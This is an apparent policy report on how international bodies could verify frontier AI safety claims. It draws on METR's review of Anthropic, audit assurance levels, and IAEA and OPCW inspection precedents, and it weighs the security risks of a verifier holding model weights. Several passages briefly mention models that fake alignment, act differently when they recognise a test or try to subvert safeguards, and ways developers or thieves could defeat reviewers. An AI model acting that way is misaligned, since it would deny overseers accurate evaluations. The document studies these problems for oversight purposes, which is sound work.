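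The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its software and tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Five employees first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of them had never directly answered the question. METR's original review lists this as a significant issue, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

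A careful reader could find these faults without any AI, although it helped that METR had studied how badly people judge AI's effect on their own work. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because its own evaluations supported it and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would have asked Anthropic for much more information. An international body reviewing an unreleased model would have no record of public use, and it would have its own evaluation results only if it had tested the model.

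So an audit of the documents could show that Anthropic had not proved its case, but not whether its conclusion was true. Under a strict burden of proof, the lack of proof would have been enough to hold the model back, even though METR thought the risk was very low. The review also took more than seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April. METR didn't investigate whether AI research is a good early warning for other fields, partly because it lacked expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons.

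### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk assessors have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic could veto METR's earlier reviews, but under the new arrangement it can only require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute.

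Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic thinks an outside evaluator needs independence, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and enough expertise to notice when an evaluation has failed, for instance because the model pretended to be aligned. Expertise is the hardest of these to grant by contract.

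On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not encourage the models to subvert safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

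The companies also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic funds the work of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

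### Promises and laws

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines include storing records of what AI agents did in a form nobody can alter. They don't cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each stage of development, but its own staff and a board committee oversaw the decisions.

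September's voluntary White House accord adds outside auditors. As the National Law Review explains, each company promises to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The accord sets no qualifications or testing methods for auditors and doesn't require companies to publish the audits.

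California has made part of this compulsory. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, says the state's SB 53 leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, but gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, so developers now have a legal duty to produce evidence that too few people are able to judge. Fortune (2026) reports that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act says developers of models that could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access.

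### How much an audit can establish

In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by OpenAI's former policy chief, launched with a proposal for describing how far people can rely on an audit. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI assurance levels:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
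|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing the model | Abilities that standard tests expose | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months, with internal documents and interviews | Negligence and selective reporting | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years, with full access to models and decisions | Most concealment, including major undeclared runs | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips | Several million dollars a year |
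| 4 | Continuous, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues thought that only the first level was achievable when they wrote, but that the fourth might be possible by late 2027 with large investments. METR's arrangement with Anthropic still falls short of the third level because METR doesn't have access to the design of the models.

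They describe the fourth level as "treaty-grade" and think the United States and China might need it to verify cooperation on safety. Most of its extra assurance comes from tamper-evident records, destructive tests of sample chips, surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, none of which requires the auditor to have a frontier model. But their example of a finding at this level, that a developer kept to agreed restrictions on fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities, is about the developer's conduct. Even an auditor that nobody can deceive may not know whether a model lacks a capability.

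### How developers could mislead a reviewer

A developer could run many tests and report only the reassuring ones. If a dangerous model has a 30% chance of appearing safe in any one test, a developer that runs ten independent tests has a 97% chance of getting at least one reassuring result to report. The remedy is to agree on the tests in advance and have the developer keep a signed record of every run. Unreported tests would also add to the unexplained compute in the site's accounts, although small tests would fall within the margin of error.

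Reviewers may also not know what is missing. A person familiar with the developers' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. An agreement could list what every safety case must contain and count any gap or redaction against the developer. Interviewing employees would also help, if they feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

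The amount of evidence is a growing problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. If each of the 180 attempts in the worked example left a transcript of 500,000 words, six people each reading 60,000 words a day would need 250 working days to read them, and a developer's AI could produce more transcripts within hours.

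Reviewers can read a random sample, search the rest with ordinary programs, and require a short argument that links each claim to its evidence. They can also refuse to count anything they haven't had time to check, which gives the developer a reason to be brief. Sampling works less well if the only revealing passage is in a single transcript. An AI assistant might find that passage, but only if the reviewer can trust the assistant and it is capable enough to recognise why the passage matters.

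### Proof between rival states

A state has more ways to deceive a reviewer than a company does. It can order several organisations to tell the same story, punish informants and refuse access on grounds of national security. METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, but had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them. A Chinese reviewer of an American military laboratory, or an American reviewer of a Chinese one, would probably not accept such summaries.

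In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that rivals should cooperate without waiting until they trust each other. Dong points out that Cold War arms control used seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections so that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions. For AI, Dong proposes rigorous pre-release tests that third parties can repeat, and tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, backed by cryptographic proofs that outsiders can check.

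Dong also distrusts safety cases as American institutions use them, and includes the term among those that have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy". According to Dong, Beijing sees an evaluation system based on US companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Washington gets little reassurance from a safety pledge that outsiders can't verify. Dong therefore wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to decide together which capabilities to test and what evidence to require.

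This would make the procedure fairer, but it wouldn't make inability easier to prove. Dong acknowledges that models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test, and that states will continue to argue about red lines and test data. Even with cryptographic proof of the results, the two sides would have to agree on whether the test was good enough.

The burden of proof also applies only to models that a state declares. Nobody submits a safety case for a secret model, so the verifier would still need chip counts, compute accounting and whistleblowers. A national regulator can block a release, but an international body might only be able to report that a state had failed to prove its case.

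### The expertise reviewers still need

If developers have to prove compliance, the verifier avoids most of the work of evaluation, such as building the harness, paying for thousands of attempts, training the model further and running long laboratory trials. If the agreement specifies a fixed test, domain experts, engineers and perhaps some older AI should be enough to check that the developer ran it properly.

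For an open-ended claim, the reviewer has to judge how much better the elicitation could have been. A strict burden of proof protects the public when the reviewer knows it is uncertain, but not when a weak case convinces it. A cautious reviewer with little expertise can also block harmless models. If it could recognise a sound case for only 60 of 90 such models, developers would have to hold back the other 30, and states might abandon the agreement.

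METR could judge Anthropic's evidence partly because it tests frontier models itself and knows how such tests go wrong. A reviewer that only read safety cases would gradually lose this knowledge as models changed. Its staff would need to test new models regularly, but they could do this with access to the developers' models, so the reviewer wouldn't need a model of its own.

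## How the IAEA and the OPCW get their technical expertise

A verifier that can use frontier models without owning one would partly resemble the existing nuclear and chemical inspectorates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has no nuclear weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, has no chemical weapons. Both rely on laboratories and specialists from their member states, including states they inspect.

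Both bodies have modest budgets. In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards (checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons) in 190 states, with over 3,000 field activities at more than 1,300 sites. Safeguards cost roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s. The OPCW's total budget for 2026 is €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification (OPCW, 2025). Britain gave the taskforce that became AISI more than the OPCW's total budget when the taskforce launched.

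### From a swipe to a finding

IAEA inspectors look for undeclared nuclear work by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths. Enriching uranium releases tiny particles that settle on floors and equipment and are very hard to remove completely. The inspectors seal the cloths in bags and send them to the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Staff there screen each sample for radioactivity and replace its label with a code. They then divide the samples between the agency's Environmental Sample Laboratory and laboratories in member states, whose analysts don't know which country a sample came from.

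The analysts pick out single particles and measure how much of the uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about ten billion uranium atoms, of which about 72 million are uranium-235 in natural uranium and about nine billion in typical weapons-grade uranium. An analyst can measure this difference without knowing how to build a bomb. Another laboratory can repeat the measurement decades later, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

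The IAEA can check a laboratory's results by sending the same material to another laboratory, or by including a sample whose composition it already knows. Its evaluators then compare the results with what the state declared, and any particle that doesn't fit still needs an explanation. When inspectors found highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003, Iran blamed second-hand centrifuge parts. Pakistan, where the parts had come from, lent the agency some components for comparison, and by 2005 the results largely supported Iran's account. The agency also found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared Iranian sites it visited in 2019 and 2020, and spent years asking Iran where the particles had come from.

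The agency couldn't do all this laboratory work itself. According to the undated paper *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, its laboratory at Seibersdorf analysed nearly all samples of nuclear material but could handle at most 20% of the environmental ones. Of about 600 environmental samples a year, at least 480 had to go to other laboratories. The network had 25 qualified laboratories in twelve member states and the European Commission, and according to the paper it had grown very little while the number of samples doubled. More money would solve most of this shortage of capacity, since the methods are well understood.

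### Weapons specialists on loan

Particles that inspectors collect can show that a state enriched uranium, but not whether it had a workable bomb design. When the IAEA has had to judge that, it has borrowed specialists from states with nuclear weapons.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material but missed a secret weapons programme. The UN Security Council then gave it much wider powers. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying huge pieces of equipment away from a site near Fallujah. Specialists recognised them as parts of calutrons, electromagnetic machines that the United States had used to enrich uranium for its first bomb and later abandoned as inefficient. The specialists needed to know 1940s technology, which Western analysts had not expected Iraq to use. In September, another team seized documents about Iraq's bomb design.

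Such documents are difficult for an international agency to handle because its staff come from many countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states with nuclear weapons may not help others acquire them, so the agency has to limit who sees a design. The Security Council faced the same difficulty in December 2002, when Iraq submitted some 12,000 pages about its past weapons programmes. The five permanent members, all nuclear powers, received complete copies. The ten elected members received a version without the details that could help someone make a weapon, and had to trust the permanent members about what was missing.

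South Africa's case depended more on accounting. In March 1993, the government disclosed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs. The IAEA added weapons specialists from member states to its team, but the main question was whether any highly enriched uranium was missing. Inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much it could have produced, and compared this with the amount South Africa had declared. They also examined what remained of the weapons programme and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. The agency found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back. Compute accounting applies the same reasoning to chips instead of an enrichment plant.

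The IAEA relied heavily on other states' intelligence to investigate Iran. By 2011, more than ten member states had given it information about suspected weapons work, such as experiments with detonators and computer models of nuclear explosions. Specialists judged whether the documents made technical sense and were consistent with each other. Some of the states that supplied documents would not let the agency give Iran copies, so Iran had to answer allegations without being able to read all the documents behind them. In December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort until the end of 2003 and continued some activities afterwards, but had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills.

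That judgement came 12 years after the main effort had ended. It was still useful, because a bomb design from 2003 would work just as well in 2015. If an inspectorate took 12 years to judge an AI model, the model would be obsolete by then.

These cases offer limited support for relying on borrowed experts to verify an AI agreement. Iraq, South Africa and Iran were using technology that specialists in the lending countries had mastered decades earlier. An AI agreement would cover the states with the most advanced models, and the verifier might be able to borrow sufficiently advanced experts only from those states' rivals.

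A closer precedent is a joint project that the IAEA, the United States and Russia ran from 1996 to 2002 to design instruments that could check plutonium from dismantled warheads without revealing anything about the warheads' design. The instruments would take detailed measurements behind a barrier and show inspectors only whether the object passed agreed tests, such as containing more than a set amount of plutonium. The states never used the system, but it is technically similar to running an agreed capability test inside a sealed chip. Both require the parties to know in advance which property to measure.

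### Laboratories that test each other

The OPCW relies on member states for most of its important laboratory work. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, any laboratory in a member state can apply to analyse samples for the organisation, but it has to pass regular tests. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 states. Many are military, including ones in China, Russia, Iran, Britain and the United States. For biomedical samples, such as blood and urine, the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024) lists 18 laboratories in 14 states.

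In a proficiency test, a laboratory receives samples that may contain hidden chemicals and has 15 days to report what it finds. *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024), written by the head of a Turkish laboratory, explains that the samples come with blanks and controls, and that a laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there. Often one or two chemicals are missing from the reference databases, so the analysts have to work out their structures.

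A laboratory must take a test at least once a year. To keep its status, it needs three A grades, or two As and a B, in its latest three tests. As of March 2026, the OPCW had suspended four of the 29 laboratories. Judging by the published grades, they were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. The Polish laboratory had received two As before a single C, so one poor grade can be enough for suspension.

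Rival states help run the tests. For a biomedical test that the OPCW (2025) announced in October 2025, a British defence laboratory was to help prepare the samples and a Chinese military laboratory was to help evaluate the results. Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* describes British scientists' months of quality checks for an earlier environmental test.

For real cases, the OPCW sends portions of the same sample to at least two laboratories and doesn't announce which ones. The inspected state can usually keep a portion for its own analysis. In 2024, Ukraine gave an OPCW team a grenade shell and two soil samples from a trench. The OPCW (2025) reports that two laboratories, working separately, found the riot-control agent CS in samples from both the grenade and the trench. The team needed records to link the chemical to the place, so it also checked the time and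 location data in Ukraine's digital files and confirmed an unbroken record of who had held the samples.

Most inspections don't involve laboratory analysis. Of the OPCW's 200 inspections of industrial sites in 2024, six included sampling. The organisation could inspect 5,072 declared facilities, so at 200 inspections a year it would visit the average facility about once every 25 years. Inspectors visit the riskiest sites much more often. In 2024, they went to 39% of facilities that handle the most tightly controlled chemicals, but only 3% of ordinary chemical plants.

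The OPCW has its own laboratory in the Centre for Chemistry and Technology near The Hague. The centre opened in May 2023, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical weapons watchdog opens new lab as end nears for deadly munitions*. The OPCW's *Centre for Chemistry and Technology* reports that the project's €33.5 million budget came entirely from voluntary contributions. The OPCW also trains inspectors and member states' experts in the 5,700-square-metre building. In the Ukrainian case, its laboratory prepared the samples and the designated laboratories analysed them. This arrangement gives states that distrust the OPCW's staff a result from scientists they may trust more.

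### A list that changes slowly

To identify a chemical, an analyst measures properties such as how it absorbs infrared light or how its molecules break into fragments, then compares the results with a reference database. In January 2026 the OPCW (2026) released version 28 of its database, which contains several kinds of measurement. It also released a smaller version that inspectors can take to a site. Inspectors need the inspected state's agreement to use the data on chemicals outside the convention's lists, so they may carry equipment that could identify a chemical but not be allowed to look for it.

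Both experts and member states must approve new data. A group of experts first checks each measurement and has to reach a consensus. The experts then propose the data to the director-general, who asks the Executive Council, made up of member states, to approve them (OPCW, 2024). In late 2025, the experts were reviewing about 350 sets of data on unlisted chemicals that they had evaluated earlier but not yet sent to the Council (OPCW, 2025). The lists are long, and states declared 2,236 of the chemicals on them between 1997 and 2023, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC).

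These lists did not include the nerve agent used to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. It was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down identified the chemical, and OPCW-designated laboratories confirmed the result. States added Novichoks to the lists in November 2019, and the January 2026 database release still included new data on the chemicals added in 2019.

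The OPCW could respond before anyone updated the lists because the convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. Its laboratories could also study the substance, since a skilled chemist with a good sample can work out the structure of an unfamiliar molecule, and the structure will be the same whoever examines it.

Finding a chemical is still easier than explaining its history. OPCW's *TWG on Chemical Forensics End of Mandate Report* (2026) discusses combining chemical analysis with comparisons and other evidence to learn more about a sample than what it is. In Syria, the new government is helping the OPCW investigate the former government's programme. Inspectors visited eight undeclared locations there in November 2025 and January 2026 and took 15 samples from three of them (OPCW, 2026). An earlier sample from one location had tested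 positive for a chemical warfare agent, so the inspectors went back for four more. Syria's declaration had remained incomplete for more than a decade before the government changed in December 2024, and good laboratories could not make up for the lack of access and honest answers.

### Publishing data and leaving the verdict to states

An inspectorate can also leave the hardest judgements to its members, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization does. Although its treaty has never entered into force, the organization runs over 300 of a planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. They detect earthquakes, underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

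A data centre combines the signals, estimates each event's time, location and size, and filters out events that look natural. It sends member states the raw data and its analysis. Under the treaty, states decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion. When the stations recorded a large event in North Korea in September 2017, for example, the organisation published the event's location and size, and governments drew their own conclusions.

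An AI body could work similarly, by running agreed tests, sharing the scores and logs with its members, and letting each state decide whether a model was too dangerous. The body would not need a vote on what the results meant or frontier AI to interpret them, but some of its members would need frontier AI. Universities around the world employ seismologists who can tell an explosion from an earthquake, but only a few states might have the AI and the staff to find the revealing passage in millions of pages of test transcripts. The other members would have to rely on what those states told them, as the Security Council's elected members did in 2002.

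### Applying these methods to AI

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the IAEA uses to assess a state's nuclear programme and looks for equivalents in AI. The agency combines a state's own declarations, inspection results, and outside information such as news reports and satellite images, and checks each source against the others. Krawec rates possible AI equivalents by how technically difficult they would be, who would have to cooperate, who would want them, and how soon they could start.

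For example, a database of public information about AI developers gets a high rating because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by developers get a medium rating because developers already publish some information but would have to agree to publish more. A detailed list of the hardware in each data centre gets a low rating because it requires a central body that can compel companies to report.

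The IAEA's version of the database already uses some AI. A program collects articles twice a day and predicts how relevant each one is, but analysts confirm or discard every entry.

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" has many critics. Krawec cites Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* and Christopher Hobbs's *The Nuclear Governance Model Won't Work for AI*, among others. According to Krawec, critics usually object to the organisation as a whole because of differences in the technology, the ease of enforcement, and the role of states. Krawec sets these objections aside by asking only which individual tools would work.

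That is a fair way to defend the tools, but the enforcement objection still applies to the hardware list, because no existing body has the power to demand one. The technology objection is harder to avoid. Krawec's three worked examples all involve collecting information about developers and their equipment, and none involves testing what a model can do.

How well the older methods carry over depends on what the verifier has to establish:

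| What the verifier checks | Nearest precedent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | IAEA lists of nuclear material | Well, provided inspectors can find the undeclared ones |
| Identity of a model's weights | Matching a chemical to a reference database | Very well, because a hash gives an exact match, but it doesn't show what the model can do |
| Logs of training runs | South Africa's enrichment records | Well, if inspectors can re-run samples of the work |
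| Result of an agreed capability test | The pass-or-fail plutonium instruments | Well, until the test becomes too easy or irrelevant |
| Absence of unknown abilities | Unlisted chemicals in proficiency tests | Poorly, because an ability may appear only with the right prompts and tools |

A model's weights are the closest thing in AI to a chemical sample, because they are a physical record that a laboratory can store and copy. But a chemist can compare a molecule's structure with known poisons, whereas an evaluator can't yet tell what a model can do by inspecting its weights.

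AI also changes much faster than chemical weapons do. The OPCW's members took about 21 months after the Salisbury attack to add Novichoks to their lists. In that time, the length of cyber task that the best models can complete would grow about 22-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months, and about sixfold if it doubled every eight months. A committee that needed rival states to agree on each new test would often approve tests that were already too easy for the latest models. States could instead let technical staff change the tests within agreed limits, as the OPCW does when it chooses the chemicals for a proficiency test.

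Those proficiency tests may be the most useful practice to copy. National AI institutes could take turns preparing models with hidden abilities, and an institute would have to find enough of these abilities before it could test models for the international body. Elicitation methods change quickly, so an annual test would probably be too infrequent.

Sending the same model to several institutes would also help, but they would have to combine their results differently. If two chemical laboratories disagree about what is in a sample, at least one has made a mistake, and a third can help resolve the disagreement. Institutes that get different results from the same model may all have worked carefully. Failing to get a model to do something proves much less than succeeding, so the body should act on the highest confirmed result.

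## The risks of giving an international body frontier AI

The fourth premise of the argument for frontier AI is that the verifier must control the AI it uses. The most direct way is for an international body to own frontier models, or even train them. This would go further than anything the nuclear and chemical inspectorates do. A body with frontier models would attract thieves. It could also become too powerful, or learn secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

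### Four ways to hold a frontier model

The body could train its own models or store copies of its members' weights. It could also run a sealed copy, whose weights it cannot read, or have only query access, sending questions to a model on someone else's machines.

| Holding | What a thief could take | What the body could do |
|---|---|---|
| Training its own models | Weights, training methods and skilled staff | Build stronger models for any purpose |
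| Storing members' weights | Every model in the store | Run or retrain the models, if it has enough chips |
| Running a sealed copy | Weights, but only by breaking the seal | Use the model in the ways the seal's software allows |
| Query access | Passwords and records of past questions | Use the model until the lender stops it |

The table lists holdings from most to least risky. Training comes first because it gives the body the means to make a successor, and staff who leave take the knowledge of how to do so with them. But storing weights could be worse if theft is the only concern, because a single break-in might give the thief the best models of several states.

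The body can do some of its work without frontier AI. For example, it needs only a hash of the weights to confirm that a developer has deployed the model that inspectors tested.

### One more place to steal from

Suppose a model's weights are already in five places, each with a 2% chance of theft in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

A sixth place with equally good security raises the total chance of theft to 11.4%. If the sixth place has a 20% chance of theft, the total rises to 28%. The danger therefore depends mostly on whether the body can protect the weights as well as the developers do.

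International organisations have a mixed record of protecting sensitive information. In November 2012, hackers published the contact details of more than 100 scientists associated with the IAEA, which they had taken from an old server (DW, *Hackers steal atomic contacts*, 2012). The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, was confident that they had not stolen safeguards information but admitted that the agency didn't know everything about the incident (The Jerusalem Post, *Hackers didn't steal sensitive nuclear information*). A more serious loss came to light in 2025. The IAEA had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained its confidential documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask (Institute for Science and International Security, *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*).

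In April 2018, four Russian military intelligence officers parked a hire car at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. The boot held equipment for breaking into the organisation's network over wifi, with the antenna hidden under a jacket. Dutch officers interrupted them while the equipment was running, according to ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). The Moscow Times' *Dutch Authorities Say They Disrupted Russian Attempt to Hack Chemical Weapons Watchdog* reports that the OPCW was then working to identify the substance from the Salisbury attack.

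As the OPCW's host, the Netherlands was responsible for its security, and British intelligence helped, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. An AI body could also rely on its host, but the host would need a very good intelligence service, and the other members would have to trust the host not to use its position to spy. Few countries are likely to satisfy both the United States and China.

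The host can also help keep out spies who apply for jobs. In 2022, the Dutch intelligence service AIVD stopped a Russian intelligence officer from starting an internship at the International Criminal Court, which was investigating possible Russian war crimes. He had posed as a Brazilian, and such a cover identity generally takes years to build. AIVD (2022) thought he could have recruited sources, gained access to the court's computers and perhaps influenced its cases. Keeping spies out is harder for an international body than for a company because the body is expected to employ people from rival states, some of whom may be under pressure from their governments.

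*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, defines five levels of security for weights. The lowest is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest to withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. RAND judged that no developer could reach the highest level at the time, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. An international body would have to ask for that help from some of the agencies it needed protection from.

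A body that never trains models can avoid much of this risk. It needs fewer chips and fewer people who understand frontier training, and it has no valuable methods to lose. If it runs a sealed copy of a model, it can also restrict the facility's outgoing connection to a low speed, such as 1 megabit per second, because inspectors mostly need text from the model. At that speed, sending out a terabyte of weights would take 93 days, which gives guards time to notice the theft. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the body would also need to search people at the door and forbid anyone from entering the machine room alone.

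### Who directs the body's models

Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could centralise information and power. Frontier AI would increase this risk if the body also decided who may train a model. Whoever controlled the body could delay rivals' applications while improving its own models, and learn from the training code that every developer had to declare. They could also use its AI to search member states' software for flaws. Members might struggle to notice these abuses, because they would have agreed to limit the AI that could have helped them do so.

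A member could gain this control without an open takeover, for instance by paying most of the budget, hosting the machines or supplying the senior engineers. The body could reduce this risk by dividing control of the model among several parties, so that it runs only if enough of them supply their keys. If the model needs five of seven keys, five parties would have to collude to misuse it, but any three could stop the body from using it, perhaps to protect an ally from inspection. Requiring more keys makes misuse harder but also makes it easier to block legitimate use.

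Keys control only whether the model runs, so staff could still misuse its answers. The members could require the body to log every question and let inspectors from several states read the logs. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, particularly if the equipment that detects a violation can also shut down the chips. This would prevent the body's staff from acting on an AI's finding alone.

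### Proposals for a joint laboratory

Some proposals call for concentrating AI development in an international body. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a nuclear precedent. In it, the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities. No state could have vetoed the punishment of violators, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and wanted the weapons banned first.

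In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a similar arrangement for AI, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and enforce a ban on all other developers, who could still make narrow AI systems. The proposal is attractive because it would end the race between developers and leave fewer places to guard. However, it does not address whether states would accept such a ban or how they would enforce it.

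Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson raise the main objection in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024). They argue that merging Western projects would concentrate power by removing the competitors that now limit each developer. They also doubt that a merger would clearly improve security, since a single project would have less to defend but would attract stronger attacks. More governments would watch an international laboratory than the project they discuss, but it would have no outside competitor.

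A less ambitious option is a joint laboratory for safety research. Lewis Ho and colleagues consider one in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), but note that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies developing frontier models. Those companies might also be reluctant to give the laboratory access to their models.

If a joint laboratory has a monopoly on frontier AI, it would probably have better AI than anyone it inspects, but someone else would have to inspect its own models, which would be the most dangerous. If other developers keep building frontier models, the laboratory has to keep up with them to remain useful for verification, which adds another competitor to the race that the agreement is supposed to slow. In either case, the laboratory's members should separate the people who build models from those who judge whether states are complying.

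### How inspections reveal other secrets

An international body can collect information that is useful to an enemy even if all its staff are honest. Coe and Vaynman (2019) call this the transparency–security trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter a state from cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep to the agreement.

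Their model expresses this as two limits on how open a state can be. In a simplified version that ignores the cost of cheating and any delay in the rewards, a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, monitoring detects it with probability τ. The state loses the benefits of the agreement, worth S, if the effort either succeeds or comes to light. Success brings a gain G. The state will comply if

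[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G.

If λ is 10% and the gain from cheating is four times the value of the agreement, the detection rate τ has to be at least one third. If the gain is seven times that value, τ has to be at least two thirds. An agreement is possible in the first case but not the second if any monitoring with a detection rate above one half would expose enough military secrets to tempt the other side to attack, because only the first case allows a rate below that limit.

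The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to oversee the disarmament of Iraq, had this problem. It depended heavily on UN member states for intelligence and staff. TIME reports that the United States lent it a spy plane and that the experts Russia sent included a senior KGB officer.

At UNSCOM's request, the United States also installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. It gave UNSCOM the parts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes newspaper reports that information from UNSCOM's work helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. US officials blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard its weapons and its regime.

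Gellman (1999) then reported in The Washington Post that US agents had spied on Iraq's military for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that the technicians who installed and maintained UNSCOM's video system had hidden antennas in it. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether UNSCOM knew. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a UN panel later recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan. That would reduce the risk of spying, but it would also reduce the inspection body's access to rare expertise.

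Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections mainly because it feared they would help the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior US officials took its refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons. If a state barred inspectors from a data centre, it would be similarly hard to tell whether it was hiding a forbidden training run or legitimate intelligence work, since the same chips could be used for either.

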